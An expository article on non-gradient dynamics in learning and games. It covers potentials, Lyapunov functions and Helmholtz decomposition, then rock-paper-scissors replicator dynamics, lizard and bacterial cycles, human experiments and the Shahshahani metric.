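# Non-gradient dynamics in learning and games

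## Vector fields with and without a potential

In learning and games, non-gradient dynamics are processes of change that do not move downhill on any single function. They are usually contrasted with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which repeatedly calculates the slope of an error function and moves the network's weights a small step against it, so that the error falls. Many processes look similar from outside but work differently. Two players who each adjust to the other may chase one another in circles, and so may hosts and their parasites. Some of these processes still come to rest, and an observer may then want to say that they were minimizing something. Whether that description is correct depends on the vector field behind the motion.

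### The symmetry test

A vector field gives the direction and speed of motion at each state. If the state is a list of n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the field is a list of n functions f₁, …, fₙ, and the state obeys the equation x′ = f(x), where x′ is the rate of change of x over time. A trajectory is the path the state follows from a given starting point. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a trajectory that starts there stays there.

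A potential is a single-valued function V whose slope gives the field f. For downhill motion, f = −∇V, where the gradient ∇V is the vector of partial derivatives of V and points in the direction of steepest increase. This motion is called a gradient flow. Which direction is steepest depends on the metric, which defines the length of a small step. The metric here is Euclidean, but a field that is not a gradient in this metric may be a gradient in another. Along a gradient flow, V changes at the rate ∇V · f = −|∇V|², which is negative except at equilibria, so the flow never returns to a state it has left.

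A more thorough test uses the Jacobian, the matrix J whose entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. If f = −∇V, each entry is minus a second derivative of V, and second derivatives of a smooth function do not depend on the order of differentiation. So ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ, and the Jacobian is symmetric at every state. *Closed Vector Fields*, a set of University of Sydney lecture notes, derives this condition in any number of dimensions. The converse, that a symmetric Jacobian implies a potential, holds only on a simply connected domain, where every closed curve can shrink to a point without leaving the domain.

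A field with a symmetric Jacobian can lack a potential if its domain has a hole. The standard example is the angle field, (−y, x)/(x² + y²), which is defined everywhere in the plane except the origin. It appears as an exercise in the College of Charleston's *Conservative Vector Fields*, and MathReference's *Vector Calculus, Equal Mixed Partials* works it out. Both cross-partials equal (y² − x²)/(x² + y²)², so the Jacobian is symmetric at every point in the domain. Yet the integral of the field around the unit circle is 2π. The integral of a gradient around any loop is zero, because it measures the net change in a function and the loop ends where it began. The angle around the origin serves as a potential near any one point, but it increases by 2π with each lap, so no single-valued function on the whole punctured plane has this field as its gradient.

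Math Insight's *How to determine if a vector field is conservative* explains the failure using Green's theorem, which adds up the circulation at every point inside a loop to get the circulation around it. This works only if the field is defined at all those points, and the angle field is undefined at the origin. A state that follows the angle field circles forever, even though the field passes the symmetry test at every point along the way. Such holes are not a major concern for most learning problems, because a network's weights range over a whole Euclidean space and a player's move probabilities form a convex set, neither of which has holes.

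### A spiral that converges without a potential

Take two numbers x and y that obey

x′ = −a x − w y
y′ = w x − a y

with constants a and w. The Jacobian is the same everywhere, with rows (−a, −w) and (w, −a). Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(J + Jᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(J − Jᵀ), where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. The symmetric part here has rows (−a, 0) and (0, −a), and for positive a it pulls every state straight toward the origin. The antisymmetric part has rows (0, −w) and (w, 0), and it turns the state about the origin at w radians per unit of time. Unless w is zero, the Jacobian is not symmetric and the field has no Euclidean potential. The loop integral confirms this: around a circle of radius R it comes to 2πwR².

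The eigenvalues of J solve (λ + a)² + w² = 0, so they are −a ± iw. The real part sets the speed of approach and the imaginary part sets the speed of turning. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) gives the general version for a linear field with a diagonalizable Jacobian. Near a stable equilibrium, real eigenvalues produce only attraction, complex eigenvalues produce both attraction and rotation, and purely imaginary eigenvalues produce only rotation. Symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues, which is why ordinary gradient descent does not circle a minimum.

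The squared distance from the origin, r² = x² + y², changes at the rate

2x(−ax − wy) + 2y(wx − ay) = −2a r².

The terms in w cancel. If a is positive, r² decreases along every trajectory at a rate that does not depend on w, even though the field is not a Euclidean gradient when w is nonzero. The state moves downhill on the bowl r², but its direction differs from steepest descent by an angle whose tangent is w/a. When w is ten times a, that angle is about 84 degrees, so the motion is nearly sideways. A plot of r² alone over time would still be identical to the one for gradient descent (w = 0).

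### Potentials, Lyapunov functions, conserved quantities and limit cycles

A Lyapunov function never increases along trajectories, and r² is one for the spiral. In fact r² is a strict Lyapunov function, meaning it decreases everywhere except at equilibria. A potential is always a Lyapunov function for its own gradient flow, but the spiral shows that a Lyapunov function need not be a potential.

Lyapunov functions also exist much more often than potentials. *Construction of Lyapunov functions using Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition* (2019) notes that one is known to exist around every asymptotically stable equilibrium (an equilibrium that keeps nearby states close and draws them in), though writing it down is often hard. This matters for claims about optimization because whenever a process settles robustly at a point, some function decreases along the way. Saying that such a function exists therefore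 adds nothing to the observation that the process settles.

When a = 0, the squared distance is a conserved quantity, meaning that it stays constant along each trajectory. Every state except the origin moves around a circle with period 2π/w. A push outward moves the state to a larger circle, where it remains.

A limit cycle looks much the same over one lap but responds differently to a push. It is an isolated closed orbit that nearby trajectories approach or leave. To get one from the spiral, replace the constant −a by 1 − r²:

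x′ = (1 − r²)x − w y
y′ = w x + (1 − r²)y

The distance r from the origin now obeys r′ = r(1 − r²), so it grows inside the unit circle and shrinks outside. Every trajectory except the equilibrium at the origin approaches the circle. After a push, it returns to the circle but may be ahead of or behind where it would otherwise have been.

| Motion | Euclidean potential | Strict Lyapunov function | Non-constant conserved quantity | Limit cycle |
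|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the origin (a > 0, w = 0) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Spiral to the origin (a > 0, w ≠ 0) | no | yes | no | no |
| Circles of every size (a = 0, w ≠ 0) | no | no | yes | no |
| Approach to the unit circle (−a replaced by 1 − r², w ≠ 0) | no | no | no | yes |

The entries refer to continuous functions on the whole plane. Two arguments explain most of the entries that rule out a function. A strict Lyapunov function cannot exist if there is a closed orbit, because it would have to decrease all the way around the orbit and still return to its starting value. A non-constant conserved quantity cannot exist if all trajectories approach the same point or the same circle, because a continuous function that is constant along each trajectory must then take one value everywhere. A Lyapunov function that is not strict can coexist with a limit cycle. In the last example,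 (1 − r²)² decreases along trajectories everywhere except at the origin and on the unit circle. On the circle, it stays at zero while the state keeps moving.

### The Helmholtz decomposition

Helmholtz's theorem partly answers how much of a non-gradient field is a gradient. *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) uses a form of the theorem in which a smooth field that decays fast enough at infinity is the sum of a gradient and a field with zero divergence. The divergence is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian, and it measures the rate at which a small volume of starting states grows or shrinks as the states move.

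All change of volume therefore comes from the gradient part. On its own, that part generically carries states to points where its potential is flat. The divergence-free part preserves volume (Liouville's theorem), so on its own it has no attracting points or cycles, because an attractor would have to shrink a volume of starting states. In the spiral, the gradient part has potential ½a r², and the remainder is the rotation w(−y, x). The divergence is −2a, so a patch of starting states shrinks in area like e^(−2at), however fast it turns.

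The spiral field does not decay to zero at infinity. But Suda (2019), in *Application of Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition to the study of certain vector fields*, shows that every linear field has a Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition, and that the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of its matrix give one. Suda also proves that if the gradient part is perpendicular to the other part at every point, its potential never increases along trajectories. The two parts are perpendicular in the spiral, so its potential is a Lyapunov function.

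The symmetric and antisymmetric parts of a linear field are at right angles everywhere only if its matrix is normal, meaning that it commutes with its transpose. The matrix of the field x′ = −x + 4y, y′ = −y is not normal. Both eigenvalues are −1 and every trajectory converges to the origin, but a trajectory starting at (1, 1) at first moves away from it. The symmetric part gives the potential ½x² + ½y² − 2xy, which equals −1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the origin, so it must rise at some point along that trajectory. Suda's formula for two-dimensional linear fields splits the same field into parts that are at right angles, and its potential, proportional to (x − 2y)² + 5y², falls all the way to the origin.

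A field may have several Helmholtz decompositions, some of which are poor guides to its behaviour. The decomposition is not unique because fields such as (x, −y) are both gradients and divergence-free, so they can go into either part. *Quasi-potential landscape in complex multi-stable systems* (2012) removes this ambiguity by requiring the potential to vanish at infinity, and treats separately the question of whether the resulting potential is a Lyapunov function. Suda adds that a change of coordinates does not preserve the decomposition. The phrase "rotational component" therefore has a definite meaning only for a specified decomposition and metric.

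The decomposition can be informative when it is well behaved. *Geometric decomposition of planar vector fields with a limit cycle* (2024) explains that in two dimensions, the divergence-free part is the gradient of a second function, turned by 90 degrees. For the limit cycle above, the gradient part has the potential ¼r⁴ − ½r² and the other part is again w(−y, x). The rotation sets the period, 2π/w, while the gradient part determines the stability, so that a small displacement from the circle decays like e^(−2t). On the circle, the gradient is zero, so all the motion comes from the rotation.

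### Games

In the definition that Legacci and colleagues follow, a finite game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its payoff is the expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. A rule by which players revise their mixed strategies is a vector field on the set of all such strategies. The game itself can also be decomposed into a potential part and a harmonic part.

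The same definition of equilibrium works when actions are numbers, and the spiral then arises from a game. Let one player choose x and pay the loss ½a x² + w x y, and let the other choose y and pay ½a y² − w x y. If each follows the downhill slope of their own loss in their own variable, they move according to x′ = −a x − w y and y′ = w x − a y. Both players perform gradient descent, but their joint motion is not a gradient flow, because y affects the first player's slope with coefficient w and x affects the second player's with coefficient −w, while a gradient flow would require these coefficients to be equal. With a = 0, the losses sum to zero and the players circle the Nash equilibrium at the origin without approaching it. Berard and colleagues observe that the combined field of a pair of neural networks in training is also, in general, not the gradient of any one function.

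### Convergence and optimization

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent and still reaches the right answer if its current estimate is overwritten halfway through. Another is a tree that regrows after someone cuts it. Billiard balls do not qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

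By this definition, the spiral with positive a is an optimizing system for every value of w, but the circles at a = 0 are not. The limit cycle is also an optimizing system, with the whole circle as its target set. Flint's essay correctly excludes a satellite, since a nudged satellite stays in its new orbit, but later gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle. An idealized satellite belongs with the circles at a = 0, because a conserved quantity rather than an attractor keeps it in orbit.

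The definition leaves open whether any function is being optimized, and Flint means it to apply without first identifying an optimizer or its intentions. The wiki entry *Defining optimization* says that most attempts at a definition count any trajectory inside a basin of attraction as optimizing, however simple the system, and calls such cases boring. The two-player spiral is one such case, but it is interesting because r² falls steadily even though neither player has r² as a loss. If the players start at x = 1, y = −1 with w larger than ½a, the first player's loss is ½a − w, which is negative, and at the equilibrium it is zero. That player moves downhill on their own loss at every moment but finishes worse off, because the other player's moves also change that loss.

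## Rock-paper-scissors as the standard example of cycling

In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors. If successful strategies spread through a population playing this game, a surplus of rock favours paper, a surplus of paper favours scissors, and a surplus of scissors favours rock again, so the population can cycle. The same equation can produce inward spirals, closed orbits or outward spirals, depending on how the payoff gained from a win compares with the payoff lost in a defeat.

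### The replicator equation

Suppose that Nᵢ individuals use strategy i and that each reproduces at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff Uᵢ, so Nᵢ′ = UᵢNᵢ. The strategy's share of the total population N is xᵢ = Nᵢ/N. The quotient rule gives

xᵢ′ = Nᵢ′/N − xᵢN′/N = xᵢ(Uᵢ − Ū),

where Ū = ΣxⱼUⱼ is the average payoff. This is the replicator equation, and the motion it produces is the replicator dynamics. A strategy's share grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the average. Adding the same birth or death rate to every strategy has no effect, because it changes Uᵢ and Ū equally. The equation also describes people who copy each other, if the chance of copying rises in proportion to the difference in payoff.

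Let a win pay w, a loss −l and a tie 0, with w and l positive, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. The payoffs are

U₁ = w x₃ − l x₂
U₂ = w x₁ − l x₃
U₃ = w x₂ − l x₁.

They add up to w − l. In the average payoff, each pair of different strategies contributes w − l times the product of their shares, so Ū = (w − l)s, where s = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁. The logarithm of xᵢ changes at the rate Uᵢ − Ū. Summing over the three strategies gives

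d/dt ln(x₁x₂x₃) = (w − l) − 3(w − l)s = (w − l)(1 − 3s).

The factor 1 − 3s equals ½[(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)²], so it is positive everywhere except at the centre, where all shares are 1/3. The product x₁x₂x₃ is largest at the centre, at 1/27, and falls to zero on the edges of the triangle of possible shares. The sign of w − l therefore determines whether the population drifts toward the centre or toward the edges.

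If w is greater than l, the product rises and the population spirals in to the centre. The negative of the product is then a strict Lyapunov function in the interior of the triangle.

If w equals l, the game is zero-sum, the product x₁x₂x₃ is conserved, and every trajectory off the centre is a closed orbit around it. These orbits rule out a potential in any metric, including the Shahshahani metric, which weights a change in xᵢ by 1/xᵢ. They are also the simplest case of the recurrence found in many larger zero-sum games. Over a full lap, ln x₁ returns to its starting value, so its rate of change, U₁ = w(x₃ − x₂), averages zero. The same holds for the other two strategies, so each share averages exactly 1/3 over the lap, as it would in a population at rest at the centre.

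If w is less than l, the population spirals outward toward the cycle of corners, where almost everyone plays rock, then almost everyone plays paper, then almost everyone plays scissors. Near the rock corner, paper grows at rate w while scissors shrinks at rate l. The longer the population stays there, the rarer scissors becomes, and the longer it later takes to invade paper. Each stay is about l/w times as long as the one before, so the stays roughly double when w = 1 and l = 2. In a finite population the rarest strategy soon dies out, and the cycling ends.

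The speed of rotation comes from the Jacobian. At the centre s is at its maximum, so small displacements do not change Ū to first order. The displacements ξᵢ = xᵢ − 1/3 therefore obey ξ′ = ⅓Aξ, where A is the payoff matrix with rows (0, −l, w), (w, 0, −l) and (−l, w, 0). For displacements that sum to zero, the eigenvalues are

(l − w)/6 ± i(l + w)√3/6.

The difference between l and w sets the growth or decay of the spiral, and their sum sets the rate of turning. For w = l = 1 the period of a small orbit is 6π/√3, or about 10.9 time units. Orbits near the edge take longer, because the population slows down at the corners.

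### Discrete steps push the population outward

These results assume continuous change. If the population instead moves in steps of size h, each step multiplies xᵢ by 1 + h(Uᵢ − Ū). With w = l, Ū is zero and the three payoffs sum to zero, so the three multipliers average 1. Positive numbers that average 1 have a product below 1 unless they are all equal. The product x₁x₂x₃ therefore falls at every step, and the closed orbits become outward spirals. This happens because each step follows a straight line tangent to the orbit and lands outside it.

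For w = l = 1 and small h, the outward drift is the same as in a continuous game where l exceeds w by h. Large steps can also turn an inward spiral outward. Near the centre, the spiral stays inward only if h is less than 3(w − l)/(w² + wl + l²), which is about 0.43 for w = 2 and l = 1. We therefore can't infer from an outward spiral that losses outweigh wins without knowing the step size.

### Lizards and bacteria

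Male side-blotched lizards come in three throat colours, each with its own mating strategy. Orange-throated males dominate blue-throated ones and hold large territories. Yellow-throated males sneak into those territories to mate. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely, which gives them an advantage over yellow-throated ones. The frequencies of the three types cycle over about five years. Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, fitted a game model to these lizards with parameters estimated in the field.

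The replicator equation assumes that offspring inherit their parent's strategy. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found that this is probably wrong for yellow males. They compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found a single region that separated the two colours. All 44 orange males had two copies of one variant, while 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of another. Of 20 yellow males, 16 also had at least one copy of this second variant. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with this variant turns yellow if he fails to get a territory. In 14 years of field surveys, the frequencies of blue and yellow rose and fell together, as this account predicts.

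The new genetics also changes the predicted cycle. The older model, with one gene variant per colour, cycles every 44 generations. One version of the new model cycles every six, much closer to the five years observed in the field. However, that version assumes a particular rule for how many males turn blue rather than yellow, and only some versions of the new model cycle. If a single gene frequency described the whole state, a smooth continuous-time equation could not produce a cycle, because the frequency would have to pass through the same value moving in opposite directions. Having separate generations may therefore contribute to the cycle. Corl and colleagues also mention selection on females and climate as possible causes. Fourteen years contain fewer than three full cycles, too few to distinguish a sustained cycle from a damped one that the weather keeps restarting.

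Keeping all the gene variants is a separate problem in small populations. In simulations of 100 lizards over 1,000 generations, a variant disappeared in 91% of runs of the older model. This happened in only 3% of runs of the new model when 40% of the males carrying the blue variant turned yellow.

Corl and colleagues describe examples in other species as rare. The examples they cite include a 2002 experiment by Benjamin Kerr, Margaret Riley and colleagues with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes colicin, a toxin that kills the sensitive strain. A resistant strain outgrows the producer because making the toxin slows growth, and the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance also slows growth. In well-mixed flasks, the producer eliminated the sensitive strain and the resistant strain then displaced the producer, so the cycle stopped partway. On undisturbed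 plates, where cells interact mainly with their neighbours, all three strains survived, and patches of each advanced into patches of the strain it beats. The plates show that a cyclic relation can maintain diversity through local replacement, even if the overall frequencies do not cycle regularly.

### Human players in continuous time

In experiments with people, researchers can set the payoffs directly. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Moshe Hoffman and colleagues that used l = 1 and w = 0.1, 1 or 3, one value for each regime. Groups of eight played 100 rounds and, on average, chose each action close to a third of the time. Hoffman and colleagues reported no evidence of cycles, although play was further from equilibrium when w = 0.1.

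Cason and colleagues let groups of eight players adjust their mixed strategies almost continuously for 180 seconds, while a coloured map showed which choices currently earned the most. The Nash equilibrium was 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. Compared with a tie, a win raised a player's payoff by more than a loss lowered it in the stable game, and by less in the unstable game. A third game was also unstable but reversed which strategy beat which. Six independent groups played each combination of payoffs and adjustment rule.

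To detect rotation, they drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted crossings in each direction. Their index is the difference between counter-clockwise and clockwise crossings divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to 1. *A Comment on “Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game”* (Wang, Zhu and Xu, 2013) later corrected two errors in the counting. When players' mixtures moved gradually toward their chosen targets, the payoffs clearly determined the direction of the cycles. The corrected index was 0.87 in the stable game, 1.00 in the unstable game and −0.93 in the reversed game.

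The payoffs had less influence on the speed of the cycles. In the stable game, the corrected counts imply that a cycle took about 21 seconds with gradual adjustment and about 9 seconds when changes took effect at once. With the adjustment rule held fixed, Cason and colleagues found no significant difference in frequency between the stable and unstable games. This agrees with the eigenvalues near equilibrium, −6 ± 9√3i and 6 ± 9√3i, which have the same imaginary part.

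Theory predicts that the cycles in the stable game would die out, but they did not. Even late in each block of five periods, play remained about 0.1 away from equilibrium. The cycles usually shrank from the first period to the last, and more time might have reduced them further. Random choices could also explain why the cycles persisted even if the equilibrium attracts play, because a damped spiral that receives repeated random pushes keeps turning in the same direction without settling. In a group of eight, one person can shift the average mixture by as much as an eighth.

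Cason and colleagues also compared the size of the cycles in the unstable game with the predictions of several learning rules. The replicator equation predicts that the cycles grow to the edge of the triangle. Under best-response dynamics, where the population moves toward the best reply to its current mixture, the cycles should approach a fixed, smaller triangle inside the first. The observed cycles were smaller than either prediction and fitted a best-response rule with errors. Large steps can sustain cycles under this noisy rule too. At one noise level, the stable game's equilibrium attracts the population only if it moves less than 0.3 of the way to its noisy best reply at each step.

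### Human players in rounds

Researchers disputed whether people also cycle when everyone chooses at once in separate rounds. Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game, and the corrected count agreed when the line started at the Nash equilibrium. Wang, Zhu and Xu then moved the starting point and found significant rotation. This evidence is weak, partly because they searched the whole triangle for starting points, which makes a significant result easier to find by chance. When players could choose only pure strategies, the new index was just 0.14, with 4.1 crossings one way and 3.3 the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that play circles its own average, but in that condition their starting point was no nearer to average play than the Nash equilibrium was.

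*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports a larger experiment that gives better evidence. Sixty groups of six students played 300 rounds each, with random pairing every round. Players saw only their own result and their opponent's action. A win paid a, a tie 1 and a loss 0. Relative to a tie, a win is worth w = a − 1 more and a loss l = 1 less, so the orbits are closed when a = 2. For each group, the researchers calculated the average angle per round through which its mix of actions turned about the centre. They excluded one group whose members hardly ever changed their action.

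| Payoff a for a win | Replicator regime | Replicator frequency near the centre, relative to a = 2 | Observed cycles per round | Cycles per round in the response model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | outward spiral | 0.55 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| 2 | closed orbits | 1 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| 4 | inward spiral | 2 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 9 | inward spiral | 4.5 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 100 | inward spiral | 50 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

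The average cycling frequency was significantly positive at every payoff, and the cycling did not weaken in the second half of the game. Each cycle took about 32 to 56 rounds. The rotation was small compared with the noise, and 11 of the 59 groups rotated in the opposite direction overall. If the players had chosen independently at the Nash equilibrium, every transition would have been as frequent as its reverse (detailed balance), so there would have been no net rotation.

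The replicator equation correctly predicts the direction of cycling but not its speed. The predicted frequency is proportional to l + w, which equals a, so it should have risen fifty-fold between a = 2 and a = 100. The observed frequency did not vary significantly with a.

Wang, Xu and Zhou explain the cycles by how players responded to their last result. Winners tended to repeat their action. When a was 2 or more, losers most often switched to the action that would have beaten their opponent, so someone who lost with scissors to rock moved to paper. If everyone follows these tendencies and repeats their action after a tie, and rock is slightly too common, then rock meets scissors more often than paper does. More losers therefore switch to paper than leave it, while rock loses players, so the group shifts from rock toward paper. The response model in the table uses the measured probabilities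 of staying or switching after a win, a tie or a loss. It fits the data closely, which shows that these responses are enough to generate the cycles, but its probabilities come from the same games that it reproduces. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review, calls the model phenomenological because it does not explain how players acquire these probabilities. According to the review, the group can cycle even if individuals are equally likely to switch in either direction, provided that the chance of staying depends on the last result.

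In this model, a group that maximized its average payoff could cycle in either direction or barely at all. Wang, Xu and Zhou list three of the best response rules from a large random sample, for groups in which everyone uses the same rule and a is greater than 2. Groups using the first rule complete only 0.003 laps per round, while those using the second complete 0.189 forward and those using the third 0.190 backward. Their average payoffs exceed that of random play by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.034 times (a − 2), respectively.

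### Measuring cycles by angular momentum

In games with more strategies, play can rotate in more than one plane. Later experiments measure the rotation for each pair of strategies by its angular momentum. If uₘ and uₙ are the displacements of the two strategies' shares from a reference point, the angular momentum is uₘuₙ′ − uₙuₘ′. This is twice the area swept out per unit of time, with a sign that gives the direction. Averaging it over many rounds can reveal a rotation too weak to see in the raw path.

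*Human Social Cycling Spectrum* (Wang and Yao, 2021) derives the corresponding prediction from the Jacobian. A complex eigenvector gives each strategy an amplitude and a phase, so any two shares trace an ellipse whose area is π times the two amplitudes times the sine of the phase difference. The angular momenta are proportional to these areas. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the shares sum to 1, so all three pairs must have the same angular momentum apart from sign. A game with more strategies allows a stricter test. Wang and Yao applied the method to data from the O'Neill game, a zero-sum game with four actions per player and 28 pairs of shares. For the fastest rotation, the replicator equation predicts angular momenta with sizes in the ratio 9:3:1:0, and they report finding this pattern.

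Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Theory and Experiment of Dynamic Structure in Four-strategy Game*, ran new experiments on a ring of four strategies. Each strategy beats the one before it for a payoff of 1, except that the first beats the last for a payoff of a. For each of two values of a, eight groups of six played 1,000 rounds. The replicator equation predicts no rotation between strategies 2 and 4, equal rotation in the pairs 1–2 and 2–3, and opposite rotation in the pairs 1–4 and 3–4. The data fit all three predictions, but the second and third follow from the first because the shares sum to 1. The pair 1–3 provides separate evidence, since its rotation reversed between a = ¼ and a = 4, as predicted. The sizes of the rotations matched less well. At a = 4, rotation in the pair 1–2 was only about 1.5 times as strong as in the pair 1–4, compared with a predicted 2.5 times.

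In a game with five strategies, the replicator equation has two rotations, or modes. Wang, Yao and Wang (2022), in *Eigen mode selection in human subject game experiment*, varied one payoff to change the speed of each. At the two settings where one mode should stop, the measured pattern correlated mainly with the other, at 0.84 and 0.98. At two more settings, where the modes rotate equally fast, the researchers expected both to appear equally strongly, but one dominated each time. The replicator equation does not determine the relative strength of the modes at these settings, because the size of each rotation depends on where play starts. An estimate based on players' short-sighted responses to current payoffs correctly predicted which mode dominated.

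Angular momentum is therefore good evidence of a cycle's direction and shape but weaker evidence of the learning rule behind it. In simulations of the four-strategy game with a = ¼, replicator learning gave an angular momentum of 0.0004 in the pair 1–2, a rescaled version of the replicator rule gave 0.0565, and a noisy best-response rule gave 0.0023. The value for human players was 0.0046. All three rules produced rotation in the same direction as the human players, although the largest simulated value was more than 100 times the smallest.

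## How the choice of metric decides whether a flow is a gradient

When wins and losses are equal, rock-paper-scissors has closed orbits, so it has no potential in any metric. Many other fields have no closed orbits but still fail the Euclidean symmetry test, and some of them are gradients in a different metric.

A metric gives each state x a symmetric positive definite matrix M(x), and the length of a small step v is √(vᵀMv). To find the direction of steepest descent on a function L, compare all velocities of the same length and pick the one that lowers L fastest. The answer is proportional to −M⁻¹∇L, so the gradient flow of L in the metric M is

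x′ = −M(x)⁻¹∇L(x).

Along this flow, L changes at the rate −∇LᵀM⁻¹∇L, which is negative wherever ∇L is not zero. The metric is Euclidean when M is the identity matrix.

The Euclidean metric is a choice, because it depends on the units. Suppose we record a variable x in new units as u, with x = ku. Gradient descent in u gives u′ = −k ∂L/∂x, so x′ = −k² ∂L/∂x. If a model has two weights and we rescale only one, gradient descent takes a different path.

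The statistician Shun-ichi Amari addressed this problem in 1998 for models that output probabilities. His natural gradient uses a metric called the Fisher information, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities. The squared length of a step is the expected square of the change in the log-probability of the outcome. The name now also covers other metrics, and *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) uses it for any symmetric positive definite M.

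If the state is itself a list of probabilities x₁, …, xₙ, the log-probability of outcome i changes by dxᵢ/xᵢ. The squared length is then Σxᵢ(dxᵢ/xᵢ)² = Σdxᵢ²/xᵢ, which is the Shahshahani metric. A given small change counts as ten times longer when the share is 0.1% than when it is 10%. Among steps that keep the sum of the shares at 1, the direction of steepest ascent on a function V is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(∂V/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ∂V/∂xⱼ).

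This is the replicator equation with ∂V/∂xᵢ as the payoff of strategy i.

### One chooser with fixed payoffs

Suppose one person chooses among three actions that always pay 0, 0 and 1. The mean payoff is x₃, and the replicator equation gives

x₁′ = −x₁x₃
x₂′ = −x₂x₃
x₃′ = x₃(1 − x₃).

The shares x₁ and x₂ shrink at the same proportional rate, so their ratio stays constant and the state moves in a straight line toward the third corner of the triangle. The field is not a Euclidean gradient, even though the mean payoff always rises.

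If the field were the Euclidean gradient of some V on the triangle, then in the coordinates x₁ and x₂, with x₃ = 1 − x₁ − x₂, the partial derivatives of V would be x₁′ − x₃′ and x₂′ − x₃′. The mixed second derivatives of V would then have to be equal. But the derivative of x₁′ − x₃′ with respect to x₂ is 1 + x₁ − 2x₃, and the derivative of x₂′ − x₃′ with respect to x₁ is 1 + x₂ − 2x₃, so they are equal only where x₁ = x₂.

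In the Shahshahani metric, the same field is the gradient of the mean payoff V = x₃, whose partial derivatives, 0, 0 and 1, are the payoffs. The direction of steepest ascent depends on the metric. Euclidean steepest ascent on x₃ reduces x₁ and x₂ equally, while the replicator equation reduces each in proportion to its share.

Each player's replicator equation is steepest ascent on that player's own payoff in the Shahshahani metric, if the other players' strategies are held fixed. Legacci and colleagues adopt this metric because the Euclidean form of Helmholtz's theorem does not fit this kind of learning.

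### The triangle condition

In a population game, the payoffs change with the shares and may not be the partial derivatives of any function. Niu, Bi and van Wyk (2026) give a general test in *Reciprocity Separates Gradient Flow from Rotation in Conservative Physical Learning*. Any smooth motion that keeps the shares positive and their sum constant can be written in replicator form, with xᵢ′/xᵢ as the payoff of strategy i. The motion is a Shahshahani gradient if and only if the payoff differences pass the symmetry test. They study physical networks that learn, where a symmetric response to errors (reciprocity) guarantees a gradient but conservation of total flow does not.

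Apply the test to payoffs Uᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is what strategy i earns against strategy j. Take strategy k as the reference and replace xₖ by 1 minus the other shares. The derivative of Uᵢ − Uₖ with respect to xⱼ is aᵢⱼ − aₖⱼ − aᵢₖ + aₖₖ. The derivative of Uⱼ − Uₖ with respect to xᵢ is aⱼᵢ − aₖᵢ − aⱼₖ + aₖₖ. Setting them equal gives the triangle condition,

aᵢⱼ + aⱼₖ + aₖᵢ = aⱼᵢ + aₖⱼ + aᵢₖ,

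which must hold for every three strategies. The left side adds up the payoffs around the triangle in one direction, and the right side adds them up in the other.

In rock-paper-scissors with payoff w for a win and −l for a loss, the payoffs around the cycle sum to −3l in one direction and 3w in the other. These sums are never equal for positive w and l, so no version of the game is a Shahshahani gradient, even when w is greater than l and the population spirals in to the centre. The sums differ by 3(w + l), and w + l also sets the speed of rotation near the centre.

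Payoff matrices that satisfy the condition are symmetric matrices with a constant added to each column. A column constant raises every strategy's payoff against a given opponent equally, so it does not affect the motion. If B is the symmetric matrix, the population climbs V = ½xᵀBx, which is half the mean payoff in the game B. The mean payoff in the original game does not always increase.

### Fisher's theorem and Kimura's maximum principle

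In population genetics the matrix is often symmetric to begin with. Let xᵢ be the frequency of variant i of a gene, and aᵢⱼ the fitness of an individual who inherits variants i and j. Fitness does not depend on which parent supplied which variant, so aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. With random mating, Uᵢ is the average fitness of the carriers of variant i, and the mean fitness W = ΣxᵢUᵢ changes at the rate

W′ = 2Σxᵢ(Uᵢ − W)².

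This is twice the variance of the payoffs, so W rises until every surviving variant does equally well.

*Riemannian game dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2016) connects this model with two older claims. Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930), as usually read, says that selection among genes raises the fitness of the population. Motoo Kimura's maximum principle adds that selection raises mean fitness as fast as possible. "As fast as possible" is meaningful only if we specify which changes in gene frequency count as equally large. Siavash Shahshahani and Ethan Akin introduced the metric that specifies this, in separate works in 1979.

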